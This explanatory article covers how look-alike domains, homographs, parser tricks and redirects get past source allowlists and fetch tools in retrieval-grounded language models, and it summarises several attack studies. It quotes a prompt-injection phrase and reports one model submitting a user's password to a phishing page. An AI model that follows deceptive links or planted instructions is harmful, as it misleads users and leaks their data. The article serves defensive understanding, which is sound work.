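# Look-alike domains and the limits of source allowlists in retrieval-grounded language models

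## What is a source gate, and how do look-alike domains threaten it?

A large language model can answer a question from what it learned in training, or it can look things up first. In the second case, called grounded generation, a search service finds web pages, software adds text from those pages to the model's input, and the model writes an answer with links to them. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all offer this.

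An answer of this kind depends on the pages it draws from, and anyone can publish a page. Operators therefore often add a rule about which sites a system may use. OpenAI, for example, lets developers attach a list of up to 100 permitted domains to a search. Its sample list for a medical question includes PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov and the sites of the World Health Organization and two US health agencies. Such a list is called an allowlist, and it excludes every domain not on it. "Source gate" is a broader working label, not an established term, for any rule that determines which web sources a system may retrieve, rely on or cite.

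A look-alike domain is one chosen because people or machines will mistake it for another, such as exampel.test for example.com. It achieves very little against a correct allowlist, because a program whose list contains only example.com will refuse a page from exampel.test, however convincing the page is. But a general-purpose assistant has to search the open web, which no list of 100 domains can cover, so it relies on a model or a ranking to recognise look-alikes, with uneven results. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported a test in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity all showed shoppers risky sites, some of them impersonating real retailers. People can also put the wrong domain on an allowlist.

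### One question, from query to citation

Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a page of developer documentation for the Claude models, gives the example of a question about when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. The model decides to search and writes the query "claude shannon birth date". The search service returns a record for the Wikipedia article, with its address, title, date of last update and content. That content goes into the model's context, the text it works from as it writes. The model answers that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, and cites the page's address, its title and up to 150 characters of its text.

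This example skips a step that longer research needs, in which the model calls a fetch tool to retrieve a whole page when the search result is not enough. Anthropic restricts its fetch tool to addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, so the model cannot make up an address and open it. The address can come from a user's message, output from the developer's own tools, or an earlier search or fetch result.

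Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026), in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, describe the same process formally. A model rewrites the user's question into several queries. A search engine returns its top *k* results for each query, and these together form a set of sources *S*. The system summarises each source, and the model writes the answer from the summaries. Each sentence *i* of the answer has a possibly empty set of citations *C_i* ⊆ *S*. An impostor therefore has to get into *S* before an answer can cite it, which is why so many source rules apply early in the process.

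They can act at any step, though:

| Step | What happens | What a source rule can do |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The model writes one or more searches | Confine the search to listed domains |
| Search results | The search service returns addresses, titles and text | Drop results, or reorder them by trust |
| Page fetch | A tool retrieves one full page | Refuse addresses that are not on the list |
| Model context | Retrieved text reaches the model | Remove a page, or label it with a trust tier |
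| Answer | The model weighs what it has read | Instruct the model which sources to believe |
| Citation | The system attaches addresses to sentences | Check each cited address before display |

A rule at one step does not cover the others. Anthropic's *Web search and web fetch* describes a version of Claude Desktop in which a network allowlist controls fetching, while search depends on the company running the model. Restricting fetching there would not restrict search, and search results alone can bring page text into the context. Checking only citations also leaves a gap. OpenAI distinguishes the pages an answer cites from the pages the model consulted, and the second list is often longer, so a false page could influence an answer without being cited.

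The citation record is also vulnerable because whoever publishes a page writes its title and text, so an attacker can copy both word for word from the real publisher. The address is the only field that ties a citation to a particular site, and an attacker can choose most of the address too.

### The parts of a web address

We can compare an address on a trusted site with one on an attacker's site. Names ending in .test are safe for illustrations because nobody can register them.

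| Part | https://docs.example.com/guide?lang=en | https://example.com.attacker.test/guide?official=yes | What an attacker can choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme | https | https | Either http or https |
| Subdomain | docs | example.com | Anything |
| Registrable domain | example.com | attacker.test | Any name that nobody else holds |
| Public suffix | com | test | Any existing suffix open to registration |
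| Path | /guide | /guide | Anything |
| Parameters | lang=en | official=yes | Anything |

A host name is made up of labels separated by dots. The public suffix is the ending under which unrelated people can register names, and it may have more than one label. The registrable domain is the public suffix plus the label before it, and everything to the left of that is the subdomain. The Chromium browser project's *Guidelines for URL Display* gives bbc.co.uk as a registrable domain under the suffix co.uk. Software has to find the registrable domain from the right-hand end of the host name, but people tend to read from the left, so they may take example.com.attacker.test for example.com when its registrable domain is attacker.test.

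Registering attacker.test costs money and leaves a record. Kong, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Web Fraud Attacks Against LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* that the owner can then create any subdomain under it without further registration. The owner can also set the path at will. Adding parameters is easier still, because a meaningless one does not affect the visit. An address can also include a user name before an @ sign, so https://example.com@attacker.test/ leads to attacker.test, with example.com as the user name.

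This is why security advice concentrates on the registrable domain. Veit, Mossano and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails*, call it the most relevant part of an address for detecting phishing, because it typically identifies the website that a link will contact. But a domain's owner can give someone else a subdomain, or serve a third party's material from its own address, so even the right registrable domain does not always establish who wrote the page.

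### Kinds of look-alike domain

Suppose the trusted site is example.com. In the names below, .test stands for whatever ending the attacker buys, .com included.

- A misspelling, such as exampel.test. Registering one is typosquatting. Kong and colleagues separate the insertion of a letter (googlee.com), the substitution of one (goegle.com) and the repetition of a whole name (googlegoogle.com).
- An added word, such as example-archive.test. The trusted name appears in full and correctly spelled, so a spelling check has nothing to find.
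- A changed ending, where example.test takes the place of example.com. Many organisations do own their name under several endings, which makes this hard to judge by eye.
- An imitation in a subdomain, such as example.com.attacker.test. The attacker needs no new registration for each publisher it imitates.
- A homograph, such as exаmple.test, in which the third letter is a Cyrillic а. On most screens the two versions look identical.

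Homographs can occur within a single alphabet. WHATWG, which maintains the standard for web addresses, lists 1, l and I among the characters that people confuse, along with m and rn. When a name uses other alphabets, the domain name system stores it in a coded form that begins with xn--, and browsers decide which form to display. According to Chromium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome*, Chrome shows the coded form when a label under an ending such as .com is made up entirely of Cyrillic letters that look Latin, so a person sees something obviously odd. A language model may receive either form, depending on which one the software before it passes along.

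Code that compares a real domain name with its homograph character by character will find a mismatch. Even so, Anthropic warns developers that similar-looking characters from different scripts can bypass domain filters, and advises them to use plain ASCII names where possible and audit their lists for suspicious characters. For example, if somebody pastes the homograph into the allowlist by mistake, the code will admit the look-alike domain.

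A look-alike domain imitates another site's name, and the site it hosts often copies the original's content or design as well. Mochizuki and Noguchi cite the "Doppelganger" influence operation, whose organisers built more than 700 fake news sites in the style of legitimate media. Unit 42, a security research group, describes a newer variant called phantom squatting, in which attackers register domains that language models have invented. The group predicted the use of some of these names 18 to 51 days before an attacker registered them. Anthropic's restriction on fetching stops a model from opening an invented domain directly, because the tool will not open a name that exists only in the model's own output.

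Browsers do not solve the underlying problem either. Chromium's guidelines leave visually distinct but misleading names out of scope, on the grounds that web security relies on users knowing that google.com belongs to a legitimate organisation and google-update.com does not. In grounded generation, the user may not see the address until the answer is finished, so the source gate has to make that distinction instead.

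### What a TLS certificate proves

TLS (Transport Layer Security), the encryption protocol behind https and the browser padlock, does not detect look-alike domains. When software connects to a site, the site presents a certificate in which a certificate authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to a domain name. For an ordinary certificate, the authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, for instance by asking for a particular file on the site. The connecting software then checks that the name on the certificate matches the name it requested.

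Over plain http, someone on the network can alter a page in transit, according to Chromium, and the domain then no longer identifies where the content came from. TLS should prevent an attacker who controls neither example.com nor its keys from answering in its name. But it doesn't stop look-alike domains, because the owner of exampel.test can get a valid certificate for exampel.test.

Punycoder describes a well-known demonstration from April 2017, in which Xudong Zheng registered a domain written entirely in Cyrillic. Its coded form was xn--80ak6aa92e.com, but Chrome, Firefox and Opera displayed it as apple.com. Zheng also obtained a valid certificate for it from Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority. The certificate was accurate, because Zheng did control the domain it named. Chrome fixed its display of the name in version 58.

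Some certificates also include an organisation's name, which the certificate authority has checked. Chromium treats the display of this name as supplementary and not always available. Requiring https therefore protects a source gate against tampering in transit, but reveals almost nothing about whether the publisher is the one it seems to be.

### Three kinds of gate

An exact list checked by code is the simplest gate to reason about. The developer lists the allowed domains and the software compares each address with them, so how official a page looks has no effect on the result. Anthropic's *Server tools* says that an entry for example.com also covers docs.example.com, while an entry for docs.example.com covers only that subdomain. The finer matching rules differ between products, and even between Anthropic's search and fetch tools. The same products also offer blocklists, which exclude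 the listed domains and allow the rest. These are much weaker against look-alikes because a newly registered domain will not be on any blocklist yet.

Some systems instead ask a language model whether an address looks right. A model can catch a misspelling that nobody thought to put on a list, but the attacker chooses the name and can include text that misleads the model. *ClaimMirage* (Chiba, Nakano and Koide, 2026) tested this by giving a model one domain name per request, with no web page or ownership record, and asking for a yes or no on whether to raise an alert. Some versions of the test also supplied the imitated brand's official domain for comparison. In one of these versions, phrases such as "not-phishing" inside the name cut one model's alerts by 45.3 percentage points compared with neutral phrases of the same length.

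A ranking by trust assigns sources to tiers or gives them scores and prefers the higher ones, but it does not have to refuse any. Mochizuki and Noguchi built a scale of this type to measure existing search systems, not to filter them. The scale is based on what they call the content-injection barrier, which is how hard it is for an outsider to publish chosen content under a given publisher's name. Social platforms and self-owned sites have a low barrier, news media and companies a medium one, and universities and governments a high one. Official domains of the political party in question form a separate class.

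This gate works only if each site is put in the right tier, and sorting sites can involve the other two kinds of gate. To classify a citation, Mochizuki and Noguchi first compared its domain with a list of official ones. If it was not there, two models examined the address and its registration record, and the researchers settled disagreements by hand. Other methods score the page itself. AuthGR, which they describe, rates a page's text together with visual features such as layout quality and the density of advertisements. A copy of a newspaper's front page would presumably score well on layout. Mochizuki and Noguchi argue more generally that if anyone can publish, an attacker can tune a page to whatever the scoring rewards, so a system has to evaluate the publisher as well as the content.

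### What the attacker wants, and can do

The attacker wants the answer to contain a false claim, preferably attributed to a trusted source. In citation spoofing, the answer credits a claim to a source that never made it, or presents an impostor as the real source. The attacker can register domains, create subdomains, obtain certificates, publish pages and try to raise those pages' search rankings. The attacker cannot change pages on the trusted publisher's own site (Chiba and colleagues make this assumption explicitly) and has only public access to the model and the search engine.

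An attacker using these means must meet two conditions, which Mochizuki and Noguchi call the Retrieval Condition and the Generation Condition. The page must rank among the top results for the target question (retrieval), and the model must use it in the answer (generation). Even a perfect homograph fails if no search returns its page or if the model relies on other pages instead. Earlier work on poisoned document collections suggests that a small amount of false text can be enough, at least for narrow questions such as who runs a particular company.

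Studies differ in the starting point they give the attacker. Kong and colleagues assume that the attacker already controls one low-ranking agent in a team of AI agents, and that this agent recommends the bad link to the others, so the link does not have to appear in search results. Success rates from such a set-up are evidence about whether models recognise a deceptive address, but provide little evidence about how often models would encounter one through search.

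This differs from prompt injection, in which a page contains orders for the model, such as "ignore previous instructions". A false page can consist entirely of ordinary statements. If it gives the wrong birth date for Claude Shannon, a filter that looks for commands will find nothing to remove, and a model that refuses all instructions from web pages may still repeat the date. The boundary is sometimes unclear. Kong and colleagues describe the words "this-is-an-official-link" in a subdomain as an embedded instruction, but by the distinction Chiba and colleagues draw, they are a claim, because they describe the link as official without ordering the model to do anything. An attacker can put both orders and false claims on one page, and a defence against the orders won't remove the false claims.

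## Can a look-alike domain pass an exact allowlist?

A misspelled domain fails an exact allowlist as long as the software compares names correctly. A look-alike can still get through if the code compares the wrong part of the address, if the list contains a bad entry, or if the software connects to a different site after the check. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had a matching fault of this kind until version 1.0.111.

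### How a correct comparison works

Suppose the list holds one entry, example.com, which should cover that site and all its subdomains. A correct check has four steps:

1. Parse the address with a standard parser, which separates the scheme, user name, host, path and parameters.
2. Keep the host and ignore everything else, including any user name before an @ sign.
3. Normalise the host: put it in lower case, remove any dot at the end, and convert characters outside plain ASCII to the coded xn-- form. Do the same to the list entry.
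4. Split both names at the dots and compare whole labels, starting from the right.

If we number the labels from the right, *h_1* is the last label of the host and *e_1* is the last label of the entry. If the host has *n* labels and the entry has *m*, the check accepts the host when *n* ≥ *m* and *h_i* = *e_i* for every *i* from 1 to *m*. With the entry example.com, the check accepts docs.example.com, whose last two labels are example and com, and rejects example.com.attacker.test, whose last two are attacker and test.

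Programmers sometimes check an address by searching it as plain text. The table compares three of these shortcuts, each applied to the text after https://, with the correct check.

| Address | Prefix: starts with example.com | Substring: contains example.com | Naive suffix: ends with example.com | Correct check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| docs.example.com | Refuse | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| exampel.test | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
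| example.com.attacker.test | Accept | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| badexample.com | Refuse | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| attacker.test/example.com | Refuse | Accept | Accept | Refuse |

Even careless matching tests reject the misspelled domain. To exploit them, an attacker needs an address that contains the trusted name in full. A prefix test accepts example.com.attacker.test, a subdomain that the owner of attacker.test can create for free. A suffix test that checks only the host accepts badexample.com, which someone has to register. The prefix test also rejects the genuine docs.example.com, and a developer who responds by switching to a substring test will admit every attacker's address in the table except the misspelling.

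The suffix test is easy to fix. The code should check only the host and accept it only if it equals example.com or ends with .example.com, including the leading dot.

Docker's *Fetch Tool*, a page about the web-reading tool in its agent product, documents a matcher that works this way. An entry for example.com covers docs.example.com but not badexample.com. An entry for .example.com covers the subdomains but not example.com itself. The tool ignores case and strips a final dot, because a domain leads to the same site with or without it. If the tool didn't strip the dot, someone could add one to get around a blocklist, while an allowlist would only turn away a legitimate address. Incomplete normalisation generally makes allowlists too strict and blocklists too loose.

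### The prefix check in Claude Code

Claude Code reads web pages with a tool named WebFetch. According to Anthropic, in some permission modes the tool asks the user before fetching from a new domain, unless the domain is on a built-in list of documentation sites. The list therefore determines whether the user can check the address before the fetch.

OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026), an advisory in a public database of software flaws, describes the error, which also has the catalogue number CVE-2026-24052. Claude Code used a function called startsWith() to test whether a domain was trusted. One trusted domain was modelcontextprotocol.io, the site of a standard for connecting models to tools. The code would also have accepted modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com, whose registrable domain is example.com. An attack could have run like this:

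1. The attacker creates the subdomain and puts a page there.
2. The attacker gets the address in front of the model, for example in a file or on another web page.
3. The model calls WebFetch with that address.
4. The prefix test succeeds, so the request goes out without the user's consent.

A request can do harm even if nobody reads the reply. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that a website receives the full URL a visitor requests and that sites commonly log these URLs. If hidden instructions had caused the model to add a password to the URL as a parameter, the attacker could have read it in the log. The advisory names this data leak as the potential consequence.

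NVD's *CVE-2026-24052 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists a severity score of 7.1 out of 10, assigned by GitHub. The score reflects low attack complexity, a high impact on confidentiality and no impact on integrity. That seems incomplete for grounded generation, because the flaw would also have let the model, without prompting the user, draw on a page from a site that only appeared to be official documentation. Neither record mentions an actual attack.

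Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.111, and users with automatic updates already had the fix when OSV published the advisory on February 3, 2026. The general fix is the label comparison described above. The mistake is easy to make because a prefix test works reasonably well on paths, which go from general to specific, left to right. Host names run in the opposite direction, with the most general label on the right.

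### Punycode and entries that only look right

Domain names traditionally use only unaccented Latin (ASCII) letters, digits and hyphens. Punycode encodes other characters using only that set. In exаmple.com, for instance, the third letter is a Cyrillic а. Punycode copies the ASCII letters in order, which gives exmple, and adds a hyphen. It then appends an encoded number that gives both the missing character and its position.

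The Cyrillic а is number 1072 in Unicode, the standard catalogue of characters, and the count starts at 128 because ASCII takes up the numbers below that. Six letters leave seven places to insert another, numbered from 0, and the а belongs in place 2. So the number is

(1072 − 128) × 7 + 2 = 6610,

which Punycode writes as 4nf. With the xn-- marker in front, the domain becomes xn--exmple-4nf.com. A decoder divides 6610 by 7 and gets 944, which identifies the character, with a remainder of 2, which gives the place.

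In Punycode, the two names are visibly different, and an exact comparison can distinguish them. But normalising cannot correct a homograph that someone has already pasted into the allowlist. If the list contains exаmple.com with a Cyrillic "а", the entry looks right on screen, but the code admits xn--exmple-4nf.com and refuses the real example.com. That refusal may be the only symptom anyone notices.

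Anthropic advises developers to test their filters with homographs such as аmazon.com, which has a Cyrillic first letter (xn--mazon-3ve.com in coded form). Printing all allowlist entries in coded form would make homographs much easier to spot. Banning all non-ASCII names would be simpler, but it doesn't suit every list because some of these names are ordinary words, such as the German münchen.de (xn--mnchen-3ya.de).

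Unicode normalisation does not remove homographs of the kind Anthropic describes. It merges variants of the same character, so the full-width ｅ found in East Asian text becomes a plain e, and ｅxample.com becomes example.com. It does not change the Cyrillic а, because Unicode treats that as a different letter from the Latin a.

### Other ways to build a wrong list

Typosquatters rely on people mistyping addresses, and someone filling in an allowlist by hand may make the same mistake. If a typo puts exampel.test on the list, its owner can publish pages that pass every allowlist check.

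A model can also introduce the error if a developer asks it for reputable sites on a subject and pastes the reply into the allowlist. If the reply includes an invented domain that an attacker has registered, as in phantom squatting, a filter that matches domains correctly will admit it every time.

In Claude Code, the model can write the allowlist itself when it searches. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (Shilkov, 2025) reproduces the search tool's input format, which consists of a query and optional lists of allowed and blocked domains. An allowlist written by the model may improve the results, but it reflects the model's own view of which sites are right, so it offers no protection if that view is wrong. An organisation using Anthropic's API can reduce this risk by setting its own list. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's search documentation, the list in an individual request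 can narrow the organisation's list but cannot add to it.

Users can also add domains to an allowlist while they work. When Claude Code asks for permission to fetch a page, the user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a rule for that domain in the project's settings. A user who misreads a look-alike once has then allowed it until somebody removes the rule. Anthropic notes that the rule also applies in Claude Code's sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands, so programs running there can contact the look-alike too.

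An entry can also be spelled correctly but be too broad. If the software accepts an entry for co.uk, that entry would admit anyone who registers a name under that suffix. The Claude Code rule `WebFetch(domain:*)` allows every domain.

### When two programs read one address differently

The code that checks an address and the code that downloads the page may use different parsers. Given `https://attacker.test\@example.com/`, a browser treats the backslash as a forward slash, so it goes to attacker.test and reads the rest as a path. Some other parsers treat everything before the @ as a user name and report the host as example.com. If the allowlist code finds example.com but the downloading code goes to attacker.test, the address passes the check and the system downloads the attacker's page.

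Anthropic warns that parsers may also handle Unicode normalisation differently. For example, code that checks attacker.test／.example.com before normalising it treats the whole string as one host ending in .example.com. If later code converts the full-width slash (／) to an ordinary slash, the host becomes attacker.test. A parser that follows the current web standard rejects such a host, so the trick works only if some part of the system uses older or home-made code.

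Docker documents a related limitation: its matcher compares the text of the host and does not convert every way of writing an IP address into one form. On many cloud servers, 169.254.169.254 is the address of a service that holds configuration data and sometimes credentials. The decimal number 2852039166 is the same address, but a blocklist entry for the usual form does not match it. Docker advises operators to list the alternatives or block the address at the network level. By default, the software also refuses direct connections to private addresses, checking the actual IP address when it connects. An allowlist of ordinary domain names avoids this problem because the decimal number is not on it.

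No published attack on a web-reading model appears to have used the backslash or the full-width slash, and both tricks come from general web security. Defending against them takes little work. A program should parse the address once and give the downloader the parsed result, so that the downloader never interprets the original text itself.

### Redirects after the check

A website can redirect a request to another address, as sites often do after moving a page. Some have an open redirect, an address that forwards visitors to any destination named in its parameters. Suppose example.com has one at https://example.com/go?to=https://attacker.test/. A correct allowlist accepts this URL because its host is example.com. If the software then follows the redirect without checking the destination against the list, it retrieves text from attacker.test. The attacker doesn't need to change anything on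 example.com and can use any domain name.

When OpenAI designed protection for agents that open links, it considered restricting them to well-known sites, according to Stan Ventures, a search-marketing company that covered OpenAI's post. OpenAI reportedly judged that this would leave gaps, because many legitimate sites forward traffic elsewhere, and that strict lists would make the product harder to use. OpenAI was concerned about leaked data, but a redirect can just as easily take an agent to a false page.

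There are at least two sound ways to handle redirects. Docker checks every redirect target against the same allowlist and rejects a forbidden host before reading any data from it. Claude Code does not follow redirects to a different host. Its WebFetch tool returns a short text with the original address and the target, and the model has to make a second call to fetch the new page. That call goes through the permission rules again, so a user can see an unfamiliar domain before the fetch if the permission mode prompts them. The second call protects much less in modes that skip the prompt.

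A system that downloads a page through a redirect should check the final address against the allowlist and display that address in the citation. If it cites the starting address instead, readers will see example.com beside text from attacker.test.

### How Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters differ

The rules in the table come from Anthropic's guide to server tools and from OpenAI's *Web search*.

| Rule | Anthropic, search | Anthropic, fetch | OpenAI, web search |
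|---|---|---|---|
| example.com covers its subdomains | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wildcard in the domain, such as `*.example.com` | Error | Error | No stated rule |
| Path, such as example.com/blog | Matches pages under that path | Never matches | No stated rule |
| Both lists in one request | Error | Not allowed | Text offers one or the other, but most samples send both |
| Maximum length | No stated number | No stated number | 100 domains |

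Anthropic's treatment of paths could easily mislead a developer. If an allowlist contains only example.com/blog, the search tool will return results from the blog, but the fetch tool will block all of them. A blocklist with the same entry is worse, because it keeps the blog out of the search results but never matches in the fetch tool, so the blog can still be fetched. An earlier version of Anthropic's fetch page listed paths as supported, so older configurations may well contain entries like this. By contrast, `*.example.com` produces an error straight away, so the developer can correct it.

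Anthropic gives no maximum length for a domain list, but its search tool returns an error when a request is too large, and Anthropic says the typical cause is a long list.

Which subdomains an allowlist entry covers depends on how the developer writes it. OpenAI's sample allowlist has www.who.int rather than who.int. Under label comparison, that entry does not cover who.int itself or its other subdomains, so it probably excludes some genuine World Health Organization material. A developer may prefer that to the risk of admitting every subdomain. The same sample also has a blocklist naming Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia, which should have no effect because the allowlist already excludes all three.

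The difference between searching and fetching matters at OpenAI too. Its reasoning models can search, open a page, or look for text within a page. OpenAI describes its domain filter as a limit on results and does not specify whether it covers pages the model opens afterwards. OpenAI offers no domain filter in the older web_search_preview tool or for the search models in the Chat Completions API.

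In Claude Code, users can write permission rules for particular domains in WebFetch, but they can only allow or deny the search tool as a whole. The lack of domain rules for search matters less than it might, because the search tool returns titles and addresses without the pages themselves.

Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具*, the Chinese edition of the page on its fetch tool, describes a way around the rule that limits fetching to addresses already in the conversation. By default, the rule accepts addresses in output from the developer's own tools, some of which repeat what the model wrote. If the model writes a program that prints an invented address, the program's output makes that address eligible for fetching. Developers can now exclude particular tools as sources of addresses. An allowlist would also block the invented address, provided its domain is not on the list.

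A developer on OpenAI's forum reported that a domain filter did not always work as documented. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, the developer described 213 test cases with gpt-5.4-mini and a blocklist of fewer than 100 domains. In 13 cases, about 6%, a blocked domain appeared among the sources the model had consulted. Other runs had 5 and 65 such cases. If those runs were the same size, the rate varied from about 2% to 31%.

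One person suggested that OpenAI might be filtering after retrieval, or comparing host names inconsistently. Another could not reproduce the problem but confirmed that OpenAI's Python library left the blocklist field out of its type definitions, although the API accepted it. It is unclear whether that person worked for OpenAI. The developer then ran the same workflow two or three more times without seeing the problem again. The thread ends without an explanation, and its last activity was on September 21, 2026, according to OpenAI's forum index.

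This is one user's report about a blocklist, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI's filter and even weaker evidence about its allowlists. But it gives developers a reason to check the results themselves. OpenAI can return the full list of addresses a model consulted, so after the search developers can compare each host with their own list in a few lines of code.

Some filter failures produce an error, so the developer knows that the filter is not working. *Friction*, an undated set of notes by the tester rhyannonjoy, describes six runs using three possible names for OpenAI's blocklist setting, including the name that OpenAI now documents. The API returned an error each time.

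## Do models and their fetch tools notice a deceptive address?

Models and their fetch tools do not reliably notice a deceptive address. In one 2026 study, every AI system that could read web pages opened disguised addresses without a warning. A model that inspects addresses before they are opened can stop some of the disguised ones, but its verdict varies with the prompt, the software around it and the words the attacker puts in the address. A system that searches the open web without an allowlist may have no check other than this inspection.

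### Disguises that fetch tools let through

Browsers now catch many homographs that swap in a single foreign letter. Miao, Li and colleagues, in *BEYONDGLYPH*, a poster at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, looked for disguises that avoid those checks and described five:

- Letters that merge on screen. In exarnple.test, r and n together resemble an m. All the characters are ASCII, so a rule against mixed alphabets has nothing to find.
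- A false dot. One Unicode character looks like a full stop but need not separate labels, so what appears to be www.google can be a single label under .com.
- An invisible control character that reverses the display, which makes elgoog.com appear as google.com.
- An ending in a right-to-left script. The attacker registers "com" under such an ending, and the display order flips so that the name seems to belong to .com.
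- A misused prefix, as in xn--google.com. This name is plain ASCII but starts with the marker for coded names.

The researchers tried these disguises on 26 browsers, 12 social media apps and 17 language-model systems. They counted a system as vulnerable if it looked up the disguised domain or retrieved its content without an explicit security warning. Merged letters worked on all 26 browsers, and the right-to-left ending worked on 21. Nine of the 12 apps opened disguised links without a warning. Thirteen of the language-model systems, including ChatGPT, could retrieve web pages, and all 13 were vulnerable. The poster does not break those 13 results down by disguise.

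An attacker can easily meet this criterion. A tool that fetches exarnple.test has correctly carried out a valid request, and it could pass the test only if an extra step compared the name with well-known ones and raised a warning. The result therefore shows that this safeguard was missing. It provides little evidence about whether the models mistook the site for the real one, and none about exact allowlists, which would still refuse exarnple.test.

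The missing warning still matters in grounded generation. A browser user can check the address bar, although some mobile browsers hide it. A fetch tool downloads the page without displaying it, and the text can reach the user inside an answer from a system they trust. Miao and colleagues want software in the retrieval process to validate addresses and don't expect retraining to solve the problem. That seems right for the fetch step, where the model may not be making a judgement that retraining could improve.

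They also found that 29 of 34 services that hand out subdomains did not check the labels people asked for. An attacker can therefore get a disguised name from one of these services and avoid the stricter rules for registering a domain.

### Deceptive links in a team of agents

A model can refuse to call the fetch tool if it recognises a bad address. Kong and colleagues tested this in teams of AI agents, where one compromised agent recommended a link and the others assessed it. They counted an attack as a failure if an auditing agent rated the link "high risk" or the team did not choose it, and as a success otherwise, whether or not any agent opened a page.

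The percentages in the table are the attacker's success rates from an early version of the study, which tested 11 tricks ten times each. The version published in July 2026 lists 12. The agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in AutoGen, a framework for agent teams. Defences A, B and C were extra instructions in the agents' prompts.

| Trick | Example | No defence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
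| Inserted letter | googlee.com | 90% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Substituted letter | goegle.com | 80% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Repeated name | googlegoogle.com | 90% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Homograph | google.com with a Cyrillic о | 40% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Trusted name in subdomain | www.google.com.attacker.test | 0% | 60% | 0% | 10% |
| Trusted name in path | attacker.test/www/google/com | 10% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
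| Claim in subdomain | this-is-an-official-link.www.attacker.test | 50% | 60% | 100% | 90% |
| Claim in path | attacker.test/this/is/an/official/website | 20% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| Claim in parameters | attacker.test/?this-is-an-official-link | 60% | 20% | 100% | 60% |
| Average of all 11 tricks | | 51% | 47% | 83% | 84% |

Without a defence, the agents accepted addresses that misspelled the trusted name with an extra letter in nine trials out of ten, but never accepted addresses that used the trusted name as a subdomain. Careless matching code, such as a prefix test, does the opposite and rejects the misspelling but accepts the subdomain.

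The defences did not help much. Defence A lowered six of the 11 rates and raised the other five. It stopped every homograph, but the subdomain trick, which had always failed before, now worked six times out of ten. Defences B and C each raised nine of the rates. With the same model in another framework, MetaGPT, even Defence A raised the average rate from about 50% to more than 80%. In a third framework, CAMEL, it lowered the average from 46% to 31%.

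It is unclear why a warning would make agents more trusting. The attack failed every time when the compromised agent told the others to send users to "the secure website" at the attacker's address, but it succeeded every time after the researchers deleted the word "secure". They guess that security vocabulary makes a model more cautious, even when the attacker supplies it. The successful message gave the attacker's address undisguised, so some of the acceptance in these experiments may come from trust between agents rather than from the disguise.

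Ten trials is also a small number. A trick with a true success rate of 60% would still succeed in at least nine of ten trials about 5% of the time, so the large swings in the table are meaningful, but a difference of one or two trials is not. The ranking of team designs also looks uncertain. In the early version, teams whose agents debated resisted best, but Promptfoo's *MAS Link Deception*, a catalogue entry that summarises a later version, lists debate as the least resistant design and voting as the most.

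Attack success varied widely by model. In one MetaGPT design, the average attack success rate was 94% against GPT-4o-mini, 51% against DeepSeek-Reasoner and 27% against Qwen-Plus. Defence C cut the rate against DeepSeek-Reasoner from 48% to 28%, but under the same instructions the success rate of some attacks on Qwen-Plus rose to 100%. A developer would have to test a defence on the exact system it is meant to protect.

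### Tests with more addresses and newer models

The same lead author later ran a much larger experiment, *MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models on 61,845 deceptive addresses built from real malicious sites. The attacker could change the subdomain, path and parameters but not the registrable domain, so the set contains no misspellings. The prompts told the models to watch for attacks, and an attack succeeded if the model's reply accepted the address. Success rates ranged from 32.9% to 99.9%.

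Sentences that recommended the site worked more often (71.5%) than imitations of a known domain (60.9%). The researchers suggest that the real domain appeared in the models' training data, so the models can detect when it is in an unusual place. This could also explain why subdomain imitation failed against GPT-4o-mini in the smaller study.

The lower scores in MalURLBench can overstate how well a first attempt would work. Where an attack succeeded against a model less than 10% of the time, the researchers revised it using that model's responses and tried again. GPT-3.5-Turbo initially accepted no deceptive addresses in a parcel-tracking task, but accepted 34% after the revisions. The revised scores fairly represent an attacker who can keep practising on the model. The high scores are ambiguous because they cover only malicious addresses. Mixtral 8x7B accepted nearly all of them in all ten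 tasks, which could mean that the disguises worked or that the model accepts any link.

Most of those models were already old. Jason Meller of 1Password, which sells a password manager, reports results for eight newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on a benchmark called SCAM (*1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed*, 2026). The models worked through 30 office scenarios with simulated email, web browsing and a password vault, without being asked to look for threats. They scored points for warning the user and for refusing dangerous actions, so the score reflects more than whether they recognised deceptive domains.

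One scenario contained a link to acmecorp-sharepoint.com-docs.cloud. The hyphen after com is easy to miss, but it makes com-docs.cloud the registrable domain. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model overall, opened the page, fetched the user's real password and submitted it. It pointed out that the domain was a look-alike, and named the true one, only after submitting the password. The average score on this scenario was 13%.

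Meller then gave the models a general security guide of about 1,200 words. One rule is to read a domain from right to left "before navigating, not after". All eight models then scored 100% on the scenario, and their overall scores rose from 35–92% to 95–99%. This rule is far more specific than a general warning, which may be why it helped when the added prompts often did harm in AutoGen. However, the models and tasks were also different.

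1Password wrote both the guide and the scenarios. Meller gives no rate of false alarms on harmless requests, and a guide that made models refuse many genuine links would also have produced high scores. Still, the order of events with Claude Opus 4.6 is useful evidence for grounded generation, because a model that notices a false domain only after reading the page already has the page's text in its context.

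### Names that vouch for themselves

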